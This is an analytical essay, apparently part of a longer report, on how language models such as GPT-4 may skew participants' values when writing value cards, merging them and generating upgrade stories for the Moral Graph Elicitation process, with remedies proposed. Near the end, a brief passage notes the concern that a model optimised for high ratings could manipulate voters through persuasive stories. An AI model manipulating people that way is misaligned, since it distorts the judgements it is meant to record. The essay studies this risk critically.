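Writing a card is a kind of summarising, and a summary can keep a text's subject while changing its priorities. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 then had little training in following instructions. The researchers chose laws, speeches and philosophical passages whose values differ from mainstream American ones, had GPT-3 summarise each several times, and judged together whether the summaries kept those values.

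One text was an Australian law that makes owning a gun a privilege, conditional on public safety. Four of the six summaries kept this reasonably well, but one blamed the Greens, a political party, and one warned of confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense". In another text, the philosopher Simone de Beauvoir criticises men's wish to conquer women. Six of its nine summaries changed its values, and one of those explained why women like dangerous men. Ten of 20 summaries of a speech by the German chancellor Angela Merkel played down the constitutional duty to refugees, and some of those emphasised controlling who may come instead. Only one of 12 summaries kept the French government's view of secularism as a principle that unites citizens, and several others presented secularism as a defence against Islam.

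Summaries seemed to preserve values better when many countries had negotiated the source text together, though perhaps not as well as Johnson and colleagues suggest. They count seven of eight summaries of a United Nations convention on women's rights as faithful. A stricter reader would count six, because one describes abortion as a human right, which the passage does not mention, and another calls the UN's opinions about women "all bad". Some summaries of a UNESCO text on AI praise AI as a tool against climate change, whereas the passage calls for AI's makers to reduce the technology's environmental footprint.

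This evidence is about an early model. Johnson and colleagues call their work exploratory, OpenAI changed GPT-3 during their tests, and the version they used no longer exists. The error rates don't show how often a current model would misrecord a value, but the examples are useful for knowing what to look for. The summary of the gun law stayed on the subject of guns but put self-defence above public safety, so someone checking a card should look at which concern it ranks higher, as well as whether the right topics appear.

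### More abstract and more alike

A model's wording can also make people sound alike without moving them towards any one culture. In *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a psychological test in which people read a word and name the first words that come to mind. They took existing answers to some 12,000 words from about 90,000 English speakers, and gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each word 100 times. They raised the model's randomness setting until its answers were nearly as varied as people's.

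The model's answers were still less varied overall, and more abstract. In response to strongly negative words connected with fairness, 24% of people's associations were concrete, compared with 12% of the model's. For "prejudice", people's distinctive answers included "race" and "pride", while the model's included "stereotypes" and "biases". People also gave emotional words more often. The study tested one small model and only Western English speakers, so it offers evidence of flattening but none about differences between cultures. But a model that favors abstract words would tend to replace a participant's specific details with general nouns, as GPT-4 did when it put "loyalty and blessing" on the abortion participant's card and left out the Bible.

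Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders*, compared the lessons that people and models draw from stories in 14 languages. They took a plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages, and asked three people per story and language to write the moral, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models did the same task, each told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

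The two strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote morals that were closer to the average person's than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. But each model's morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals included the word "justice".

These two results fit together if the models' morals lie near the average of what people write. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of two people drawn at random from a population with mean *μ*. Then the expected squared distances are related by

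E[(*X* − *Y*)²] = 2 E[(*X* − *μ*)²]

so a record at the average is, by this measure, only half as far from a typical person as another person is. If every card lay near the average, each participant could find hers a fairly good match while the differences between participants disappeared. Checking the cards one by one would not reveal the loss.

Wu and Piper also sorted the morals by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. The models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's did, and rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism less often. Many human morals fitted none of the ten. For a Korean novel, for instance, a Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o, answering as a Hungarian, wrote about selfless love and sacrifice. When GPT-4o did the sorting, 35.9% of human morals fitted none of the ten, compared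 with 4.8% when Gemini did, but in both cases the share was far lower for the models' morals.

The study is small, and people's own morals were only slightly more alike within a language than between languages. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they resembled AI text, which could exaggerate the contrast. Their similarity results held when they put the discarded morals back. In a separate survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, so a participant may like a card that leaves out what was particular about her answer.

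The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) is the extreme case, because a model wrote the attentional policies without any participants. The institute built this chatbot by further training a version of Llama 3.1 on synthetic conversations in English. It collected and generated difficult questions, then used a chain of prompts to identify which policies mattered in each asker's situation. In one example, the situation is "forbidden thrills" and the policy concerns feeling "fully alive and present in the moment". The policy resembles a line from a values card, but it did not come from an interview. In the earlier formula, *w* is 1, so the record consists entirely of the model's default. The institute acknowledges that an understanding of values based on synthetic data may not match real ethical considerations.

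### Keeping the participant's value on the card

The MGE trial did not test any of the following choices, so the case for them rests on these neighbouring tasks.

After the interview and before she sees a card, the participant should write or dictate a sentence or two stating what she wants on record. Sakai and colleagues' participants changed little once they had a draft in front of them, so her wording needs to come before the model's. Writing first also gives the model more of her context to work from. Many people will write a rule, as Klingefjord and colleagues found, but the card can show the rule and the reason side by side.

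Her original words should then stay on the card. If the card shows "talk to the local religious leader" above the policy about wise mentors, she, the voters and anyone who later audits the graph can see what the model changed. The quotation need not interfere with merging, because MGE's software compares only the policies when it looks for similar cards. But the team has to remove details that could identify her.

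The model should write the card in the language of the interview, mainly so that the participant can judge the words she would use herself. The language may also affect the content. Sakai and colleagues generated emails with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English. But writing in the reader's language does not reliably prevent flattening. In Wu and Piper's study, it made Gemini's morals more varied and GPT-4o's less so, and both remained far more uniform than people's. If the team needs English cards to compare countries, it can add a translation and keep the original attached.

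Finally, in every country, including the United States, a reader from the participant's own community should compare a sample of cards with their transcripts. The reader can note who has the final say in the participant's account, whom she feels obliged to, and which practices or places she named, then check whether the card includes them. It also helps to generate a few cards from the scenario alone, because phrases that appear in both these and the participants' cards may come from the model. If a card from Lagos would suit a parent in Ohio unchanged, the reader should check the transcript for anything particular to the speaker that the card left out. Sometimes there will be nothing, because the two people value the same thing.

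## Merging values judged to be the same

Merging reduced the cards from the MGE trial to 85 values, so roughly four out of five participants appear in the finished graph only through a card from someone else's interview. Some merging is necessary, because nobody could compare hundreds of near-identical cards. But merging determines which people count as sharing a value. A value can disappear at this step even if the interview drew it out fairly and its card was well worded.

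### The merging rule

Klingefjord and colleagues start with an empty pool of canonical cards. After each interview, GPT-4 writes a card. Before the participant sees it, the software searches the pool for similar cards, and a language model decides whether one of them matches. If one does, she sees that card instead of her own. If none does, her card joins the pool. Only cards in the pool receive upgrade stories and votes.

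The model should treat two cards as the same value only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Someone told to follow the policies on one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The two cards are about equally general and detailed.
- The people who produced the cards would regard any difference between the policies as an oversight, and would agree to change both cards to match.

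These conditions are strict. A card about guidance from one's pastor and a card about people with more life experience should fail at least the first and third. But two of the conditions require the model to predict how strangers would react. Suppose one mother's card mentions her own father's approval and another's does not. Whether the model treats that as an oversight or a real difference depends on what it expects mothers to care about. The later participant can object to the canonical card, though the published rule does not cover what happens if she does. The earlier participant never gets to say whether the newcomer's card captures her value.

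Surprisingly many cards merged under such strict conditions. The participants may really have had similar values, since they discussed only three scenarios. GPT-4 may have worded their cards alike, or it may have applied the conditions loosely. The published totals fit all three explanations.

The rule may also explain why the "Religious Adherence" card in the abortion interview described earlier mentioned "loyalty and blessing" when the participant had not. The card may have come from a previous participant's interview. The published transcript doesn't show whose interview it came from, and she may not have known either.

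### How the software measures similarity

The search for similar cards uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

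MGE's software embeds only each card's attentional policies, so two cards can't match just because GPT-4 called both "Respect". But the software also can't compare anything GPT-4 left off a card.

An embedding model learns what counts as similar from its training text. If that text mostly presents pastors, therapists and teachers as people to ask for advice, cards about them will probably get similar embeddings. A believer may think a pastor's guidance is a different kind of thing from a therapist's. The language model that makes the final judgement could catch the difference, but it has learned from similar text, so it is not an independent check.

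The process wrongly merges two values only if both checks fail, with the embedding placing their cards close together and the language model accepting the match. But an embedding error alone can leave two cards for the same value unmerged, because the language model only checks pairs that the embedding search finds.

### Why the order of arrival matters

Suppose three parents answer the homework question. Card A is about a child following his elders' judgement, card B about learning from older people he trusts, and card C about finding people who help him pursue his own interests. The similarity is 0.86 between A and B, 0.84 between B and C, and 0.70 between A and C. The software merges each card with its closest match if their similarity is above 0.80, and the language model confirms each match.

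| Order of arrival | Cards left in the pool | Card that represents B's author |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and C | A |
| A, C, B | A and C | A |
| C, A, B | A and C | A |
| C, B, A | A and C | C |
| B, A, C | B | B |
| B, C, A | B | B |

If B arrives first, both other cards merge into it, and the graph shows three parents who agree. If A or C arrives first, two values remain, and B's author may count as a supporter of either. The order of arrival changes the graph even though the parents said the same things.

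This happens because value A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are far apart. It couldn't happen if each matched pair were exactly the same value. The four conditions are meant to test whether two values are the same, but a model that accepts close matches will still produce this problem.

Order matters most when a team recruits one country before another. If a team holds 200 interviews in Ohio in March and 200 in Lagos in April, with a single pool, then by April the pool already covers the most common concerns in Ohio's wording. A Lagos participant whose card is close to one of these sees the Ohio card, and her own never joins the pool. The Ohio participants have already finished, so none of them has to accept a Lagos card. Ohio's wording then also goes into the upgrade stories that people in both places vote on.

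This source of skew does not depend on the model's leaning. If people in Lagos took part first, Americans' matching values would be recorded under Nigerian wording. But the only existing pool from an MGE run is American. A team that extended the 2023 graph to other countries, rather than starting with an empty pool, would therefore give American wording the advantage everywhere.

### Wrong merges and wrong splits

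The software can mistakenly merge two different values or list one value as two. Suppose 90 of 100 participants want the girl in the abortion scenario to have wise mentors, and ten want her to accept her pastor's authority. If the software merges these values, the graph shows 100 people in favour of wise mentors. The pastor will not appear in any story or vote, and nobody could tell from the finished graph that the other value existed.

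If the software instead wrongly splits the ten into groups of six and four, both cards stay in the graph. The value looks weaker than it is, but a reader can notice that the cards are nearly the same and join them later. Nobody can undo a wrong merge unless the team has kept the original cards.

Wrong merges therefore usually harm a small group more. They also tend to go against it, because a broad card such as "wise mentors" offends hardly anyone. The ten might accept that card more readily than the 90 would accept one about a pastor's authority.

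Splitting one value into several by mistake can still do harm. In the trial, some possible arrows received too few votes to count, and a small group's value is more likely to get too few if its supporters are divided. Splitting the majority's value is also a problem, because nine near-identical cards about mentors would generate many of the stories, and each participant sees only three.

### Errors that depend on the speaker

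The MGE trial did not test whether its software merged some people's cards more accurately than others'. The best evidence that such a difference is possible comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), which studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and with their Bangladeshi hosts, about what parents hoped for their eldest child. Trained sociologists labelled 789 of the interviews. For 19 of their categories, or codes, the paper compared the sociologists' labels with those from ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The models worked from English machine translations.

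The models applied most codes too often, and some more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity, about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, such as wanting a child to become an Islamic scholar. ChatGPT found secular aspirations about three times as often as religious ones. Anyone relying on ChatGPT's labels would have concluded that these parents were much more secular than the sociologists found.

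The models' mistakes on many codes also varied with the speaker's characteristics, such as refugee status, sex and education. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child. ChatGPT's labels showed no such difference, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction. A larger sample would not fix this, because errors that depend on who is speaking don't average out.

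Small models that Ashwin and colleagues trained on the sociologists' labels had an average F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for ChatGPT. The small models' errors varied with the speakers' characteristics on only one of the 19 codes. Ashwin and colleagues kept their main conclusion in the version that a sociology journal published in 2025.

The language models in the 2023 tests are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Labelling an answer with a fixed code also differs from comparing two cards. But both tasks require a model to decide whether a person's words fit something already defined, so merging could go wrong in the same way. If the pool already holds a card about living with dignity, a model that finds secular aspirations too readily might merge a religious parent's card into it. To check for this, a team would need people's own judgements on a sample of card pairs, as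 Ashwin and colleagues needed the sociologists' labels to detect the bias.

### Whether grouping loses unusual views

A similar problem arises in public consultations, where agencies receive far more comments than their staff can sort. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models label 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops that accept food aid must stock. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule more than 92% of the time. But all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments, and they chose three or four different themes for 78.3%.

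One convenience-store worker objected that having to display a set number of items would make fresh food spoil. One model called the theme "small store burden", another "Inventory waste", and the other two "small business impact". All three labels are reasonable, but they would put the worker in different groups. The choice of model affected the themes more than the wording of the instructions did.

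When Najera and colleagues gave the models 17 categories written by experts, agreement among all four rose to 29.9%. But individual models matched a human reader's choice of theme only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues conclude that the fixed list hid the disagreement without resolving it. Some of the disagreement may come from how finely each model divides the topics. Their method for treating paraphrases as one theme also relies on a similarity cut-off that they could not justify on principle. The study covers only one technical regulation in one country, but it suggests that two models applying MGE's rule to the same cards would probably produce different sets of values.

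*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries lose minority views. In it, 18 models summarised the opinions of 1,000 Americans on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes life. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Scores were lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When unusual opinions were identified with embeddings instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Splitting people at random produced a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size does not explain the result.

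These gaps are modest, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). More important for merging, the people who felt they were in a minority and the people with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. One person argued that tariffs help restart public conversations about race, but did not see this as a minority view. A participant whose value is rare may therefore not realize that it needs protecting from a merge.

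The order of the opinions had no meaningful effect on the summaries, but order could still affect MGE's merging. The summarising models received all the opinions at once, while MGE's software handles cards one at a time and can't go back to an earlier decision.

Some researchers are less worried about grouping. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), a survey, describes experiments on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments. The experimenters had Claude sort comments by topic and considered mistakes harmless to the discussion. That seems right for Polis, where a misfiled comment is still there in its writer's own words, but in MGE a matched card never enters the graph. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours using models to group opinions but acknowledges that preserving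 minority views is difficult, because they are often underrepresented in both the training text and the summaries.

### Matching values across languages

If participants' cards stay in their own languages, the software has to recognise when, for example, a Polish card and an English card express the same value. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) explains that sentences with the same meaning should get the same or similar embeddings in every language, but that this is hard to achieve. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) examined seven values in 16 languages and found that models represent these concepts across languages, with differences caused by how much training text each language has.

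Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish and compared each post with its translation. The average similarity was 0.89, against about 0.30 for unrelated texts. But about one translation in 20 scored below 0.79, so the software, with the 0.80 cut-off from the earlier example, would have treated those posts as different from their translations.

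Programs trained to detect moral concerns worked nearly as well on the Polish posts as on the English ones. Performance dropped most for authority, though only slightly. Skórski thinks Polish speakers express authority differently, but the Polish posts kept the labels from the English ones, and no Polish speakers relabelled them to check.

A language model may treat a text and its faithful translation differently. *One Model, Many Morals* reports that its translations of moral dilemmas largely preserved the original meaning, yet the models' judgements of the dilemmas differed substantially between languages. The language model that makes the final decision on whether to merge two cards might be just as inconsistent, even when the cards' embeddings match well.

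High similarity between translations also shows only that the software would seldom split one value in two, not that it would keep different values separate. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022) raises this problem for a model trained to give sentences with the same meaning in different languages very similar embeddings, and questions whether such close alignment is desirable when moral norms differ between cultures. Cards about respect for parents, written by one parent in Lagos and another in Ohio, might have nearly the same embedding even if one parent means obedience and the other means courtesy.

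### Choosing how to merge

The simplest improvement is to merge after all the interviews. The software can then compare every pair of cards and group them only if each card is close enough to *every* other card in the group. In the example above, A and B would form one group and C would stay separate, whatever order the parents arrived in. But participants will have left by then, so the team has to invite them back to check their merged cards and vote. If it can't do that, it should at least interview people from all the countries in random order. This removes the first country's advantage, though a country that supplies most of the participants will still supply most of the canonical cards.

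For a cross-national project, it is better to merge cards within each country first, then link those that seem to match across countries while keeping each country's wording. A mother in Lagos would then be represented by a card from Lagos, and readers could see which American card the team considers equivalent. This produces more cards, which need more votes. It also does not protect minorities within a country, so a team that expects large differences between, for example, religious groups in Nigeria should merge within those groups first.

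Bilingual people should review a sample of the merges and some pairs that the software narrowly kept apart, because reviewing merges alone would miss values that were wrongly separated. They should see the original cards and decide whether the values match before they learn what the model decided. In Najera and colleagues' study, a human annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' labels, and 12 of those changes were to a theme that a model had suggested. The team should report the reviewers' findings separately for each country and language, since an overall error rate could hide a high rate in one group. It can also use their judgements to set a separate similarity cut-off for each pair of languages. Reviewers should spend the most time on cards about authority and religion, given the errors in the Rohingya interviews and the change to the abortion participant's value.

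Finally, the team should publish a merge log. For each participant, it should list the original card, the canonical card that replaced it, the similarity score, the language model's decision and the order of arrival, with identifying details removed. The Meaning Alignment Institute released data and code from the trial and says that outsiders can audit the path from an interview to a value. To audit the merging, outsiders need the cards that the software set aside as well as those it kept. Anyone could then rerun the merging in a different order or with a different model and see which values disappear.

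## Choosing which upgrades people vote on

After merging, the trial's 85 values could form 3,570 pairs, and either value in a pair might be the wiser one. Many pairs would make no sense because the values came from three unrelated scenarios, but even the sensible ones would need far more votes than the trial could collect. Its 500 participants judged three stories each, for at most 1,500 votes. A model therefore has to choose the few upgrades people vote on. If it never proposes a move from self-direction to duty, nobody can vote for one, and the finished graph will lack that arrow, just as if everyone had voted against it.

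### From a scenario to a ballot

The model starts by naming the contexts. One context in the parenting scenario was "When motivation is an issue". The parent had only asked how to make the boy "behave properly" and had not mentioned motivation, so the model could equally have named the context "when a child disobeys a parent". Voters thinking about motivation have a reason to prefer curiosity to discipline that they might not have if they were thinking about disobedience. Klingefjord and colleagues found that language models already do a good job of extracting contexts. Participants see the context when they vote on an upgrade, but they do not choose the context.

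A prompt then groups values that could be wiser or less wise versions of one another. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a plan written before the trial, proposed using prompts and embeddings to look for a value that might improve on the participant's own. She would then say whether it was more comprehensive, which she could check against her own life. In the trial, she instead judged whether a fictional person had become wiser, knowing only what GPT-4 had generated about that person.

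The grouping also affects what can count as a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish a gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which the person decides that a different good matters. They treat a move from curiosity to a healthy family environment as a shift in focus. But a mother who thinks that children study out of love for their family could see it as a gain, because for her family is the purpose of discipline and curiosity. A model that does not treat family as their purpose might never offer her that move.

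GPT-4 builds each story by answering three questions, as in the parenting example: what good the two values share, what became clearer, and how the old policies change. All three questions presuppose that the move is a gain, and none covers what the person might have lost. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately wrote the prompts so that the stories would suggest a gain, because they wanted people to judge wisdom rather than say which value they liked better. They note that this makes it more likely, though not certain, that voters will use "wiser" in the intended sense.

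The software writes new stories as values come in and picks three for each participant by their embedding distance from her own value. The people who vote on an upgrade therefore mostly care about something close to it. They probably know the subject better than others, but few people vote on each arrow. If all 1,500 votes had gone to the 100 arrows in the finished graph, each arrow would have had 15 on average. Among 15 voters from an evenly split population, at least eight will say yes half the time, and at least ten will say yes about 15% of the time.

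In a separate step, participants chose which of six cards would be wise to apply to their scenario. The software took the 12 cards with the highest rate of votes so far and the 12 newest, then showed the six closest to the participant's own card. These votes did not create arrows, but the design favours cards that early voters liked. If a run started in Ohio, cards popular there would be more likely to be shown to later participants in Lagos.

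Oddly, participants in this step chose cards from their own scenario about as often (38.2% of the time) as cards from the other two (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. Another possible explanation is that the cards are so general that one about the Capitol riot could also fit a question about homework.

### Which way the published upgrades point

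The best-documented upgrade is from discipline to curiosity. In GPT-4's story, the narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines and felt exhausted. Then, after a conversation with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily spent hours on research without having to force it. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow and achieve.

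The story is about an adult with a hobby, but the resulting arrow guides advice to a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. In the story, discipline only makes the narrator weary, and enjoyment counts in favour of curiosity with no argument for why it should.

The same three questions could produce a story in the other direction. Suppose a man used to follow whatever excited him, buying a telescope and then a guitar and losing interest in each within a month. His grandmother made him practise the guitar for half an hour every morning, and a year later he played at her birthday. Both values were about achievement and personal growth. He now understands that interest fades without discipline, and he still looks for moments when his eyes light up, but he finds them after practice. Many people who said yes to the astronomy story might say yes to this one too, so the arrow shows only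 that most people who read GPT-4's story found it convincing.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that participants in the trial judged it wiser to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They preferred finding her human mentors or helping her explore her options over giving her a bulleted list of viewpoints. They thought it better still to help her think critically about those viewpoints and apply her own critiques.

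These examples mostly favour a person's own interests or reasoning. Americans may really see wisdom this way. GPT-4 may also have proposed mainly upgrades of this sort, or the institute may have picked these few from the 100 arrows because it found them most appealing. The examples are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because a model with a cultural lean and a population with the same lean would produce the same arrows.

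Another published example describes someone who followed the Bible in every decision until an experience changed their mind. It shows that the procedure can offer a move away from relying on scripture, but not whether the procedure also offered a move towards it. The participant in the abortion interview described earlier used to be pro-choice and now looks to the Bible for guidance. Her change would make a good story of an upgrade towards relying on scripture, and many religious readers would surely agree that she had become wiser.

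"Faith-anchored personal growth", the winning value in the religious part of the graph, is less clear evidence of a lean. Voters did not replace religion with something secular, and many of them probably care about religion, since the software shows people stories close to their own values. But the result did move from religious adherence towards personal conscience. A personal relationship with one's faith is a familiar idea among American Protestants, so the vote could reflect their view accurately. Someone who believes that conscience should submit to scripture or the clergy could object only if a story had presented that as the wiser value, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether one did.

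Klingefjord and colleagues present this winner as evidence that the voting step further reduces ideology. But their measure of ideology includes strong judgements about how others should live, so a move from "God forbids this" to "consider your conscience" will always count as a reduction, whether or not the person has become wiser.

### Offering the same pair in both directions

Suppose 100 people read a story about a woman who used to do her duty to her family and learned to choose for herself, and 70 say she became wiser. Another 100 people, chosen at random from the same population, read about a woman who used to choose for herself and learned to do her duty, and 65 say she became wiser. If the software had shown only the first story, the graph would have an arrow from duty to self-direction, and if it had shown only the second, the arrow would point the other way. With both results,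 the pair is contested, and an arrow in either direction would be unjustified.

Let *p* be the share who accept the move from A to B and *q* the share who accept the reverse. If the two groups are alike, at least *p* + *q* − 1 of the population must accept both. Here that is 0.70 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.35, so at least half of the 70% who accepted the first story would also have accepted its opposite. They may agree with any well-told story of personal growth, or they may think that each woman learned something she lacked. In both cases, their acceptance is weak evidence about which value is wiser.

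The two accounts of the trial would treat this case differently. Under the majority rule in the 2024 paper, both stories would succeed, so the graph would have two opposite arrows forming a loop. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop in their graph and ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. They expect loops to reveal questions about power, in which one side must lose, and suggest handling these with a vote or separate models for different groups. But in this example, the loop would come from persuasive stories rather than a conflict.

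The stricter rule in the institute's 2023 report, mentioned earlier, would drop both stories if a substantial minority of voters saw each move as a loss of wisdom. Voters could also call a move an unrelated concern or say that they were unsure, and the institute dropped a move if the answers had high entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of voters who gave answer *i*. With four options, *H* runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 2, when the answers are evenly divided. If 70% see a gain and the rest split evenly among the other options, *H* is 1.36. If the other 30% all see a loss, *H* is only 0.88, although the disagreement about direction is much sharper. The entropy test therefore can't replace the test for a minority that favours the opposite direction.

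The institute dropped only two of its 71 candidate arrows as contested. It takes this as evidence that people agree about wisdom, and it is some evidence, because voters could say that a character had lost wisdom. But they had just read a story that favored the move. The evidence would be much stronger if participants had seen most pairs in both directions, and neither account reports how many they did. The institute released its code and a data export of the graph, so a team that wants to reuse the arrows should first check there how many pairs were reversed. That number would also show whether GPT-4 proposed more moves towards autonomy than towards duty.

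If people can choose only from the 2024 paper's three answers, a "no" could mean that they think the character became less wise, that they see the two values as separate goods, or that they found the story silly. The recorded answers would not distinguish between these reasons.

Holding the vote in several countries adds another difficulty. Suppose 80 of 100 Americans and 30 of 100 Nigerians accept the move from duty to self-direction. Overall, 55% accept it, so a majority rule draws the arrow, although most Nigerians disagree. If the Nigerians who reject the move call it a loss of wisdom, the stricter rule probably drops the arrow, and the graph no longer shows the disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues say that missing arrows like this one make a graph pluralistic and leave the trained model discretion. But the model may then fall back on its defaults, which tend to be closer to the Americans'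 answers than to the Nigerians'.

### How PageRank turns arrows into a ranking

PageRank gives each value a score that depends on the scores of the values pointing to it:

*PR*(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* Σ *PR*(*u*)/*L*(*u*)

Here *N* is the number of values, the sum runs over every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*. The constant *d*, usually 0.85, is the fraction of each score that passes along the arrows. A value with no outgoing arrows shares its score equally among all the values. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

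For example, three values could guide someone facing a family decision: following one's elders, talking it through with the family, and choosing for oneself. Voters judge talking it through wiser than following one's elders. The table shows the scores for three possible results on the remaining pair, talking it through and choosing for oneself.

| Result for talking and choosing | Following elders | Talking it through | Choosing for oneself |
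|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing is wiser | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Talking is wiser | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Contested, no arrow | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

In this example, one arrow decides which value ranks first. If GPT-4 offers only the story of moving from talking it through to choosing for oneself, and most readers like it, choosing for oneself ranks first. If GPT-4 also offers the reverse story and the pair turns out to be contested, talking it through ranks first. A chatbot trained only on the top-ranked value would give different advice in the two cases. An error in one arrow can also affect values further along the chain.

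*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* argues that if Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice's vote can also count for Carla's, because Alice has endorsed Betty's judgement in this area. The number of steps a vote can follow is adjustable, since a longer chain may find wiser values that fewer people voted for directly.

The argument is weaker across cultures. Alice, in Lagos, might think that talking with her parents is wiser than simply obeying them. Betty, in Ohio, might think that deciding alone is wiser than talking. Alice agrees with Betty about the value of talking, but she hasn't agreed about when to decide without one's parents. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume votes carry over from one comparison to the next, and they have evidence for only one step.

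Klingefjord and colleagues do offer evidence that PageRank can favor the values of people with relevant experience. Using a prompt, they found 60 conversations in the abortion scenario in which the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As the software counted more votes, "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They conclude that the method finds expert values without anyone choosing the experts in advance.

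However, the value's rise also depended on the software proposing upgrades that led to it, and another value that the women expressed might have risen if more stories had favoured it. Experience of the decision can lead people to different values. About three-quarters of the 60 conversations produced something other than "Informed Autonomy", and the participant who turned to the Bible had herself considered what she would do if she were pregnant.

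### What model-written stories may add

Even if the software offers a balanced set of upgrades, GPT-4 writes the stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-Generated Stories Favour Stability over Change*, asked gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories included national symbols, but most had the same plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. The stories mostly avoided real-world conflicts and contained almost no romance.

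This sameness matters for upgrades because a story set in Lagos could be an Ohio story with different names, and a participant in Lagos might not recognise the life they are judging. But the stories leaned towards tradition, so the model's storytelling does not always favour self-expression. In MGE, the prompt sets where GPT-4's story must end, so the choice and direction of the pairs probably affect the arrows more than the plot does.

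The upgrade story format may favour some values. Each story has to show someone changing their mind, which suits values that people discover through experience. It suits steadfastness less well. A woman who keeps a promise through years of doubt may be wise without ever moving from one value to another, so her value could appear in the graph only as the one somebody else moves to.

Language models can also write to win people's approval. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post announcing the 2024 paper, warned that heavily optimising text for high ratings would give a model an incentive to manipulate people. MGE does not train GPT-4 on the votes, but it does prompt GPT-4 to write stories that make a move seem plausible. The same reader had earlier asked whether the team had data on how changing the process affects the results. The paper compares MGE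 with a different method of public input, but not with a version of MGE that uses other stories.

The trial did not measure how far the stories swayed people, but some evidence suggests readers respond well to a model's moral writing. In Wu and Piper's study, readers preferred the morals GPT-4o wrote for stories to those written by people. In another experiment described earlier, discussing a moral dilemma with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Neither study tested whether a story can change someone's view of which value is wiser.

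Some groups may also be more open to a model's influence than others. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports two preregistered studies, with 695 Americans in total, in which more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. This was mainly because they were more inclined to seek moral guidance from many sources, and partly because they saw AI as more of an authority on morality. People who are open to advice aren't necessarily persuaded by it, and MGE presents its stories as stories rather than as advice. But if more religious people are also more open to influence from these stories, GPT-4's wording would matter most for the upgrades that religious participants vote on.

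Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's susceptibility to model bias "an obvious drawback". The institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add upgrades to the graph for people to check, but only if the AI can't produce reasoning that "sounds good" for any move it likes. GPT-4 should meet the same condition now, and offering people reversed stories would test this directly. If GPT-4 can win a majority for both directions of most pairs, the votes mainly measure how well it writes.

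### Getting better upgrades onto the ballot

As a remedy, Klingefjord and colleagues propose using real transition stories from participants' conversations. At least one person would then have made each transition, and the stories would include details from actual lives. For example, the abortion participant's story would be available whether or not a model would have generated it.

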